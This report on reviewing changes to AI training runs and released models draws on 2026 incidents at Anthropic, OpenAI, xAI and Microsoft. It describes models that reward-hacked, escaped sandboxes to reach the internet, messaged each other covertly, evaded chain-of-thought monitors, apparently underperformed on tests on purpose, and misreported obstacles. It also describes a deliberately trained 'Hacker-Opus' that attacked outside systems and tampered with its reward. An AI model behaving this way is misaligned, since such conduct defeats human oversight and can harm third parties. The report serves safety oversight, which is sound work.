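Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training, and it has been building tools to catch bad behavior during training since then. The tools began as a few classifiers and grew into an automated review of every environment before and during training runs. A person had to rule on each environment the software flagged, and Anthropic writes that by the spring of 2026, faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them.

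During the April freeze, the teams responsible for environment quality and monitoring rebuilt the underlying software, while environment owners tested and repaired their environments. Anthropic also rebuilt the review process from scratch, introducing certificates for repaired environments and an agreed specification that all rewards and environments must now meet.

Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of environments, but this figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not say how many of those a model could cheat on and how many were broken or misconfigured. A broken environment may still be dangerous if it can't be solved honestly. Anthropic says it has found that environments that allow cheating, or are impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

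The specification may prove more useful than the freeze. With a specification, a reviewer doesn't have to work out what each environment is supposed to do before judging whether an edit is safe. Software can reject an environment that breaks a rule, and a repair that stays within the rules needs much less attention. The specification also gives reviewers a fixed standard, without which two of them could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same scoring rule.

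A freeze lets reviewers catch up, but it also holds back good changes. A company could avoid most freezes by allowing only as many new environments into production each week as its reviewers can handle. Teams would then have to choose their best environments, and the queue would grow in the design stage, where a flawed task does no harm.

After the security incidents of July 2026, Anthropic paused only the higher-risk RL environments for pre-release models for several weeks and built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape them. By the end of August it had resumed most of this training. Some high-risk environments still needed a manual review, and others needed an updated classifier.

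### Accidental training on the chain of thought

During the same period Anthropic found the misconfigurations that had let some runs train on the model's chain of thought. It has since added technical measures to make a repeat less likely.

This kind of fault can come from a small edit. Suppose a scoring program should receive only the model's final answer, but an engineer reorganises the code and the program now receives the whole transcript. It gives more reward to answers that follow acceptable-looking reasoning, so a model that cheats would get more reward if it left its plan out of the reasoning. The run's scores might look normal, and reviewers who read the reasoning would see fewer alarming passages than before.

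According to the summary in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's training guidelines likewise keep the model's step-by-step reasoning away from automated graders. A company can check this easily. Before a run, and after every change to the training code, software can take two transcripts with identical answers and actions but different reasoning and compare what the grader receives from each. If the two inputs differ, reasoning is reaching the grader. Comparing inputs is better than comparing scores, because a grader that is a language model may give the same text different scores.

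### Flags that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic admits that its detectors still missed some flawed environments after the freeze. Automated monitors flagged others, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

Suppose a company has 1,000 environments, 100 of them flawed. Its monitor flags 90 of the flawed ones and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the other 900, which is 45. A third of the 135 flags are therefore false, so reviewers get used to dismissing flags. If they wrongly dismiss one real flag in five, 18 flawed environments stay in training, in addition to the 10 that the monitor missed.

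| Arrangement | Missed by the monitor | Wrongly dismissed | Flawed environments left |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| A better monitor that flags 95 of the 100 | 5 | 19 | 24 |
| The original monitor, with a second reviewer for every dismissal | 10 | About 4 | About 14 |

Adding the second reviewer helps much more than improving the monitor, and she has to read only 63 dismissals (18 wrong and 45 correct). This comparison assumes that she is as fallible as the first reviewer but makes independent mistakes. She should look at the environment before reading the first reviewer's reasons, because otherwise she will tend to agree with them.

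Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and expects environment owners to help make the monitors more precise. The owners know what their tasks are meant to do, so they can often explain a strange result. But they also want their environments back in the run, so they should supply the explanation and leave the decision to the safety team.

### What 80 defective environments did to a model

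Anthropic deliberately trained a model on these defects to find out what they can do if nobody removes them. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers trained an Opus-sized model with large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 real environments. A model had cheated in some of these environments during at least one earlier run, and quality reviewers had found that the others were open to cheating. The researchers called the resulting model Hacker-Opus and meant it to be a plausible stand-in for a model from a company that had not invested in preventing reward hacking.

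Hacker-Opus learned to cheat on the training tasks, as expected, but it also behaved badly in security tests that were unlike those tasks. Another language model simulated the response to every action in these tests, so Hacker-Opus caused no real harm. In one test, based on incidents that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported, Hacker-Opus had permission to attack only the targets inside the exercise, but it attacked an outside company's systems even after describing them as real. In another, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, it attacked its package manager (the program that installs software), stole passwords for the computing cluster, and tried to take over the grader. In a third, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but had stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus confirmed that the site looked real and attacked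 it to get the answers.

It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader would reward this. Before the extra training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. Anthropic says none of the publicly available models it tested misbehaved as badly.

The most important result for designing a notification duty is that ordinary tests barely detected the problem. Hacker-Opus appeared aligned wherever there was no obvious grader or no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research, or seek reward beyond the task at hand. One of them wrote that it was very hard to tell from normal behavioural evaluations alone that the model was misaligned. So a company can't safely let doubtful tasks into a run and rely on an audit of the finished model to find the damage. It has to review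 the tasks themselves, preferably before the model is trained on them.

The experiment does not show how many defective tasks a run can tolerate. The model could cheat in all 80 environments, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over a tenth of its production mix, some of it for other reasons. A few defective tasks among many sound ones might do much less harm, or about the same if the model cheats on them constantly. A comparison with a model trained for just as long on 80 sound environments would also help separate the effect of cheating from the effect of more training. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents and describe their conclusion as tentative.

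A contributor to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a discussion on LessWrong, doubts that repairing environments is enough. The contributor argues that a model which never cheats in training may have learned honesty or may simply have had no incentive to cheat, and that the second kind would start cheating on real tasks where it gave the model an advantage. The contributor wanted companies to detect and punish attempts to cheat in training. OpenAI's guidelines also recommend tuning graders to penalise such attempts.

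Penalizing a model for behavior that a monitor flags can teach the model to avoid being caught. Anthropic modified the classifier in its RL environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Whether to use such penalties is still disputed. An engineer should get approval before letting a monitor's verdicts affect the model's reward, because doing so may make the monitor less reliable.

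### OpenAI's hold on its largest run

Security concerns led OpenAI to address the problem. Its framework already required safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, once a model reached the risk level it calls Critical. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It had also just dealt with the Hugging Face incident.

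OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer. In the meantime, staff ran smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the model behaved, test the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, after the company put new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

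OpenAI had described several of its new requirements ten days earlier. Programs that run model-written code need stronger isolation, and network controls should prevent a single breach from opening a route to the internet on its own. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's earlier model, monitors must cover all RL training that involves tools. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

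Neither announcement gave the pass marks for the restart or named the person who decided on it. Without those, an outsider can't tell whether the run restarted because it had met a standard or because the company had waited long enough. Small runs are a sensible test of the safeguards, but they give weaker evidence about the model, since some behaviour appears only after extensive training. Anthropic detected Sonnet 3.7's cheating late in a run, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on early results.

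One of OpenAI's new rules sets a clear default for a run in progress. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

In September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The response was quick, but it came after the model had reached the internet. If a recent edit had caused the misconfiguration,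 advance notice of the edit might have led someone to test the connection first. If the misconfiguration had been there from the start, only a test of the whole environment could have found it.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more general rule, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and concedes that it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new ways at each new level of capability.

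The idea of a safety case for training predates OpenAI's proposal. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) said that developers should be able to explain why their systems were safe enough to develop, as well as to release, and counted training and fine-tuning as development. But OpenAI's proposal would apply to every frontier RL run, not only those with models at the Critical level.

OpenAI's technical guidelines cover training data, containment and monitoring. OpenAI recommends that both AI agents and people review the datasets, and that developers track whether a model recognises when it is being tested, with thresholds that would block progress. It also recommends a live monitor that can pause a run automatically, and storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them later, for instance in write-once storage.

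The operational guidelines come closer to a notification duty. As thezvi outlines them in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, staff would hold pre-mortems, in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain how, and the company would record dissents. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve the run, and developers would need to be able to pause it and roll it back. Thezvi liked the list but wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes too, so that one level of management did not hold them all. He also wanted an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a control had stopped it. This would matter a great deal in training, because a model may learn from a failed attempt and try something else.

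By November OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use inside the company, and release) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next. It adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee. These reviews happen between stages, so an engineer's edit to a scoring rule in week three of a run would not trigger one. A safety case helps with such edits only if it lists the facts it depends on, so that the engineer or software can check whether an edit would make one of them false.

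OpenAI decided that frontier training should have no live internet access, and it uses teams of its strongest models to attack the barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October as it described resuming frontier training, reports that these agents escaped hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), found new paths to the internet, and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated from each other. A reviewer should therefore treat the sandbox's isolation as a claim that needs retesting with each stronger model, even if nobody has changed the sandbox.

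Outsiders still have to take the companies' word that they follow these procedures. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside had seen the original date or would see the new one, and that Anthropic alone would decide when the work was good enough. It accepts that the delay probably happened, because Anthropic had also mentioned it in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Embedded assessors may help somewhat. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research examine the claim that "Training did not incentivize subversion". The terms, as quoted by thezvi, give Apollo access to relevant training data, checkpoints and records of interventions in training.

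### What needs a notice before a run

Before a frontier run starts, operations staff should send the safety team a plan and wait for approval. The plan should be detailed enough that most later changes either clearly fit it or clearly do not. It should state:

- the starting checkpoint, with its results on behavioural tests
- the version, owner and certificate of each environment, and the share of training that each type will have
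- what each grader receives, with the result of the test for leaked reasoning
- the tools and network connections that the model can use
- which monitors cover the run, and who answers their alerts at night
- how often the company will save checkpoints, and how long it will keep them
- which results would pause the run, and which would lead to a rollback.

Staff should agree on the last item before anyone sees a score. Once a run has used several weeks of computing power, the people in charge of it will find reasons to think a bad result is a fluke.

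### What needs a notice during a run

The safety team can review a change in the middle of a run without stopping the run. The model can keep training on tasks the team has already accepted while a new one waits for review. If the review takes three days, the run loses only the benefit the new task would have brought in that time, which is usually small compared with losing three days of all training.

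| Change | Duty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing the run or withdrawing a task | Notice afterwards | Staff should be able to stop a fault at once |
| Adding a certified task that fits the plan | Automatic notice from software | The safety team has already approved this type of task |
| Changing the mix of tasks beyond the limits in the plan | Consultation | A harmless habit in a few tasks can spread if those tasks become common |
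| Adding or editing a scoring rule or grader | Approval | It determines which behaviour the model learns |
| Letting a monitor's verdict affect the reward | Approval | The model may learn to evade the monitor |
| Changing code that controls what a grader receives | Approval, after a new test for leaked reasoning | A small edit can expose the chain of thought |
| Dismissing a flag on an environment | Approval by a second reviewer | The flaw may be real |
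| Adding a tool or network connection | Approval | The model can misuse it before anyone reacts |
| Deleting a checkpoint early | Approval | It may be the last one from before a fault |

Engineers should make these changes just after the company has saved a checkpoint, unless they are stopping a fault. Each checkpoint then corresponds to a known set of tasks and code. If five teams make changes at different hours, a rollback will remove some sound changes along with the faulty one, and staff will find it much harder to tell which change caused the problem. Setting a fixed time for changes, perhaps once a day, causes very little disruption.

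### When to roll back, and who decides

Finding a flawed task does not always justify a rollback. If the logs show that the model never exploited the flaw, it earned no reward for doing so, and withdrawing the task is probably enough. Pausing the run while someone checks is cheaper than discarding days of work on a suspicion. A rollback becomes the sensible default in four situations:

1. The model has repeatedly earned reward by cheating, or by crossing a security boundary, and has gone on training since.
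2. A bad habit from one group of tasks appears on others that gave no reason for it, as with the notes to the reviewer.
3. The run has trained on the chain of thought.
4. The model fails a behavioural test at the level that the plan set for a rollback.

Some companies will want to keep a run's progress and train the bad behaviour away. This can work to some extent, since Anthropic found evidence that environments designed to teach alignment can substantially reduce reward hacking. But Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved in many tests, so a company that retrains a model may only hide the problem. The case for a rollback is strongest after training on the chain of thought, because staff would otherwise have to check the repair by reading reasoning that the model may have learned to disguise.

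Staff should return to the last checkpoint saved before the fault began, which may be much older than the first symptom. They should test that checkpoint for the same behaviour and remove the cause before they resume training. Otherwise the model will probably learn the behaviour again.

As with other emergency changes, any engineer on the run or safety team member on call should be able to pause it without anyone else's approval. The person on call at 3 a.m. needs a tool to do this, such as Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November and its *Safety* news page lists as "A new way to track and stop AI workloads". The safety team should have to agree in writing before anyone resumes the run or, in any of the four situations above, continues it without a rollback. The research lead can appeal, but the run stays paused during the appeal.

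OpenAI's three approvers are a reasonable group to hear such an appeal, as long as all three must agree. If two were enough, the research lead and the chief scientist could outvote the head of safety. The research lead also should not judge her own appeal, so someone from outside research, such as a member of the board's safety committee, would have to take her place.

Sometimes no recent checkpoint is good enough. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had done and at staying within its permissions. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, the company hoped to run new reinforcement learning (RL) on the same base model. That would discard the RL stage and keep only the training before it. OpenAI had not said publicly which changes made the model worse, and it would need to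 know before starting again.

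## Reviewing changes to released models

OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra without taking anything away from the public because it had not yet released the model. A change to a released model can reach every user within a day, and customers are often the first to notice a fault. Such changes are common. In GPT-4o's first year in ChatGPT, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Companies also rewrite system prompts, adjust safeguards, add tools and give more people access to models.

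Developers' published frameworks call for a new review of only some of these changes, mainly those that could make a model much more dangerous.

### What triggers a fresh review

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to a new or updated deployment if it has "a plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous level of capability that no existing safeguards report covers. A safeguards report is the company's written account of how its protections deal with a risk. OpenAI gives two examples that matter for released models:

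- a significant change in how people can use the model, such as letting customers fine-tune it (train it further), if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply
- an incremental update that makes the model unexpectedly and significantly more capable.

If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

Like the nuclear industry's test, this one depends on the effect of a change, so it works only if somebody suspects an effect. A team that expects no increase in capability has little reason to look for one. OpenAI runs automated capability tests before deployment, but the framework requires them only for models it already covers.

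Even thorough tests can give conflicting results about whether an update made a model more capable. OpenAI's biological tests showed little change between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that an outside evaluator called Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. A minor update with the same ambiguous scores might not get the full assessment that a major release gets regardless of its scores.

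The exemptions are broad. OpenAI ordinarily asks for no additional safety measures when it fine-tunes or compresses a model that was below its High risk level, or trains a smaller model to imitate it, unless it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. The framework covers only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI deals with persuasion through other policies instead.

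The table applies the framework's wording to the main types of change. OpenAI mentions only fine-tuning, downloadable models, significant features, capability gains and failing safeguards, so the other entries are inferences.

| Change | Should trigger a fresh review | Probably would not |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The model becomes unexpectedly better at hacking | The model starts to flatter its users |
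| System prompt | A new prompt brings out a dangerous ability that earlier tests missed | A new prompt alters the model's tone or political slant |
| Safeguards | Evidence shows that a filter on weapons advice is failing | Staff relax a filter on insults |
| Tools | A significant new feature makes the existing reports inapplicable | The model gains a simple calculator |
| Access | Customers can fine-tune the model or download it | The same service opens to more users |

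OpenAI also allows itself to reduce safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but a company under competitive pressure would be deciding for itself whether it had met them, so its safety team should have to approve any such reduction.

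OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI thought the document no longer fitted the systems it was building, and that outside organisations would help revise it. OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team responsible for the framework in July.

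The new version does not seem to be out, so the April 2025 text appears to remain in force. In late September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices, and in November it classified GPT-6.2 Astra by the existing thresholds.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had more mechanical triggers. A model needed a comprehensive new assessment if it was notably more capable than the last one assessed, which Anthropic defined as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. It also needed one after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The six-month rule is worth copying because it catches small changes that add up, even if no engineer thinks any of them matters. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around risk reports that it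 publishes every three to six months, so those triggers no longer apply. Reports on that schedule can assess many changes together, but they are too slow to stop a bad edit.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment before a frontier model's first external release. A later version of the model needs another assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. This duty ends when the company retires the model or deploys a more capable one. The cut-off makes sense if only the most capable model poses a risk, but customers may keep using an older model for years, and a new tool or a weaker filter can still make it more dangerous.

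### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, less than two weeks after issuing the current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

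The update combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. OpenAI trains a model by rewarding answers that score well on a weighted set of signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

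For example, suppose the main signal has 8 of the 10 units of weight in the reward, and the model stays honest as long as that share is above 70 per cent. Adding a new signal with one unit of weight reduces the share to 8/11, or 73 per cent, so each of three new signals passes when engineers test it alone. Adding all three reduces it to 8/13, or 62 per cent, and the model starts to flatter. To find the cause, engineers would have to test the combined update and then retest it with each change removed in turn, which takes four tests for three changes.

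OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, safety tests that could block a launch, and an A/B test that compared a small number of users' reactions to the new version with other users' reactions to the old one. Expert staff also talked to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

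The automated results looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its blocking safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and it used its tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to block a launch. The company therefore had to weigh the favourable results against the testers' unease. It launched the model on the strength of the results, which it later called "the wrong call".

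The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, because people tend to like flattery. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault of this kind, and testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of the faulty updates and 15 per cent of the sound ones. If testers feel uneasy about an update, the chance that it is faulty rises from 10 to about 31 per cent. Suppose also that 90 per cent of flattering models and 70 per cent of sound ones do well in an A/B test. If the two kinds of evidence are otherwise independent, a good A/B result raises the chance of a fault to about 36 per cent. These figures are invented, but a good result will raise the chance of a fault on any test that flattering models pass more easily than sound ones.

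By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A company that updates a model often should keep the last good version ready to serve, because a prompt edit can only reduce a fault that came from training.

Outsiders had trouble distinguishing the cause of the flattery from OpenAI's fix for it. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and thought the differences might explain the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the prompt to fix the problem, so the comparison could not show that the old wording had caused it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the behaviour clearly contradicted the Model Spec, OpenAI's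 published description of how its models should behave. A reviewer could have checked the model against that document even without a numerical test.

OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add a sycophancy test, give more weight to expert testers, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

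### Grok's prompts

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2025, users discovered that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company to confirm it. xAI removed the instruction after users complained.

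At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account on X. Grok then began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about other subjects, and users noticed within hours. This time xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but the company said the person had circumvented it. xAI called the edit unauthorised and did not name the person or explain how they got around the review.

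xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

In July Grok failed again, far more seriously, when it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that prepares text before the model receives it. The update, which was live for 16 hours, had activated old instructions, including ones to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to fear offending people who were politically correct. Grok therefore echoed extremist posts. xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault. The company deleted the old code, rebuilt the system and promised to publish the new prompt.

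The May remedies focused on the system prompt, but the July update changed the model's instructions outside that prompt. A model's input usually also includes instructions added by other software, earlier messages and search results, so someone who reviews only the system prompt sees only part of the input. The old code also resembles Knight Capital's Power Peg.

xAI's account leaves some doubt about the cause. A few days before the failure, the company had added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it removed the line on 8 July. So anyone could read at least one relevant change in advance, and publication did not stop it. xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed the upstream code either. If a reviewer had approved it, the company needed a better test of Grok's replies as well as wider coverage.

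### The Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of their most powerful models. In June 2024 The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

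Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. OpenAI's own directors apparently found out even more indirectly. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that, after a board meeting, an employee had told one of them about the missing approval.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said that a further investigation had found small tests that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed these tests beforehand, though it approved them later. In the original article, OpenAI defended its safety record in general terms.

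The companies have not published the board's rules, so it is hard to know why Microsoft did not ask. Staff may have thought that a small test was not a release, or the product team may not have known about the board. The board's later approval suggests that it found the tests acceptable, but they had already happened by then, and a refusal would have embarrassed both companies. Neither company seems to have announced a change to the procedure in response.

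### Matching the remedy to the failure

OpenAI's reviewers saw the April update and approved it, so a stronger technical block would not have stopped it. The company needed a rule for what happens when an expert is uneasy but can't yet say why. When an expert raises a concern, the company should hold the update for, say, two working days while she and a colleague turn the concern into a test. If she said that the model felt too eager to please, they could give it 50 bad plans and count how many it praised, compared with the previous version. A manager who wanted to launch anyway would have to explain in writing why the concern was mistaken, and "users like it" would not be enough if the suspected fault was one that users might like.

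At the invented rates above, testers would be uneasy about roughly one update in five, so holding those updates for two days would delay the average update by less than half a day. But testers may stop raising concerns if they think they will annoy their colleagues, or may object to every change of style. The company should record their concerns and check later which ones were right.

A gradual release helps only if staff read conversations and look for specific faults while the release is small. If OpenAI had given the April update to 1 per cent of its weekly users for a few days, it would have exposed up to 5 million people instead of 500 million. But the A/B test was already a small release, and its results were misleadingly good.

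xAI's problem in May was that an employee could change a live prompt without the reviewer's agreement. This calls for a technical block, with no single employee able to both edit and approve. After the July failure, the block also had to cover the whole input. Software can assemble the instructions exactly as the model will receive them, leave out the user's own text, and compare the result with the version the safety team approved. Any difference should stop the update and alert someone. The same comparison should run every few minutes on the live service, since an employee with enough access may be able to switch off the block.

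This comparison would not have shown whether the July instructions were dangerous. The safety team would still have had to test them on a few hundred hostile posts, including extremist ones, before approving them. xAI's experiments after the failure identified the harmful lines, so a similar test beforehand might well have found them.

Nobody asked the board to approve Microsoft's test, so a more sensitive reviewer or a better prompt check would not have helped. The most reliable remedy is for whoever runs the servers to refuse to send public traffic to an unreleased model unless the request includes a valid approval. The agreement between the companies should also define a release as any use by people outside them, however few, so that nobody can avoid the board by calling a release a test. Both companies also need a list of which model version serves which users, because Microsoft had to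 investigate to find out what its own test had contained.

### Whether OpenAI's promises held

Later releases have a mixed record. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65 to 80 per cent. A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model, but this one came out on 27 October, when people had been using the new version for more than three weeks. OpenAI may have finished the tests before the release, but outside experts could not examine the results until it published the addendum.

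In May 2025, OpenAI admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its launch process. When it released GPT-5.1 that November, it said that, as promised, its standard pre-release safety review now included tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with people showing signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

Documentation has also become faster. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday model and published *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) the same day. Its index page, *Deployment safety*, lists further updates to the documents for released models, including two for GPT-6 Luna in October 2026. This is an improvement on April 2025, when the company did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

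It is less clear whether bad behaviour now blocks a launch. The best evidence that it can is the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose known faults were in its behaviour. However, OpenAI cancelled the release after measuring the problem and after a summer of serious incidents, which made the decision much easier than it would have been with only a tester's vague unease to go on.

OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it found were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and the changes may have been small enough for other safeguards to handle. But without a published limit on how much worse a behaviour can get, outsiders can't tell a considered exception from a repeat of April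 2025. A company could fix this by setting the limit before it runs the tests and publishing any decision to exceed it.

Published results can also change after release. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because staff had misconfigured the earlier runs. The public change log is good practice, but reviewers who compare an update with the previous model still have to check whether the old scores are correct.

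### Safeguards, tools and access

A company can make a released model much more dangerous without training it further. Axios described growing evidence that leading models can plan and carry out attacks, "especially when safeguards are lowered". OpenAI says it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring while it trains a model, and more on the model's alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access. A company that gives a released model a new tool therefore relies more on the model behaving well, which may be the least certain of these protections.

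xAI had to respond to this kind of problem in January 2026, after people on X had used Grok's image editing to make sexualised pictures of real people, including children. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers and then said it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Here xAI's round-the-clock monitoring was a poor substitute for a review before release. A safety team that heard of the feature in advance would very probably have thought of this misuse, because similar "undressing" apps already existed.

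Wider access is easier to review because a company can grant it in steps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners in June 2026, at the US government's request, and planned general release in the following weeks. The safety team can learn from each step if it decides in advance what would prevent the next one. Trusted partners are a poor sample of the public, though, because they are unlikely to attempt serious misuse and few of them will turn to the model for emotional support.

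Access can also mean permission to use a model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI planned to give only a separately approved group access to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, according to the system card quoted by thezvi. Adding a customer to that group is a one-line edit to a list, but it removes a safeguard for that customer. Someone outside sales should have to approve the edit, and a company should treat a change to the admission criteria as a change to the safeguard.

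Tightening a safeguard can also cause problems. OpenAI changed what both GPT-6.2 models would refuse after it found that they had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving forbidden answers. In thezvi's reading, the change only partly worked. A stricter filter may also block legitimate work, such as a hospital's questions about poisons. Staff can make such a change at once, but soon afterwards they should measure how well it prevents jailbreaks and how much legitimate work it blocks. Otherwise, customers' complaints may lead someone to undo the change quietly.

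A notice about a released model has to identify the exact version and every product that uses it. After the August 2026 update, "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant one model in ChatGPT and an older one in Codex and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI distinguished them by month of release in its system card. If an engineer had written only that she was loosening a filter on GPT-5.6 Sol, the reviewer would not have known which test results applied.

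## Checking evaluation set-ups and restarts after an incident

Restarting a system after an incident is a change that needs approval, even if stopping it was an emergency change that needed none. Nobody has assessed the system in its new state, although staff may feel that they are only returning to normal. They have closed connections, replaced passwords and rebuilt servers, often within a day or two, and they may have repaired a fault without understanding what led to it.

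Restarting an evaluation can be dangerous, though it can seem especially harmless because people expect tests to reveal danger. Developers often switch off a model's safeguards in security tests to find out what it can do, which leaves the sandbox to contain it. In July 2026 OpenAI restarted such tests two days after finding a serious compromise, and within a week its models had broken into Hugging Face.

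### What staff knew before the July restart

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, using tools and acting without step-by-step human direction. Their sandboxes had no direct internet access, but all of them could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI, agents in training runs had begun leaving each other messages on this server by 12 May, and by 26 May they had used it to reach the internet.

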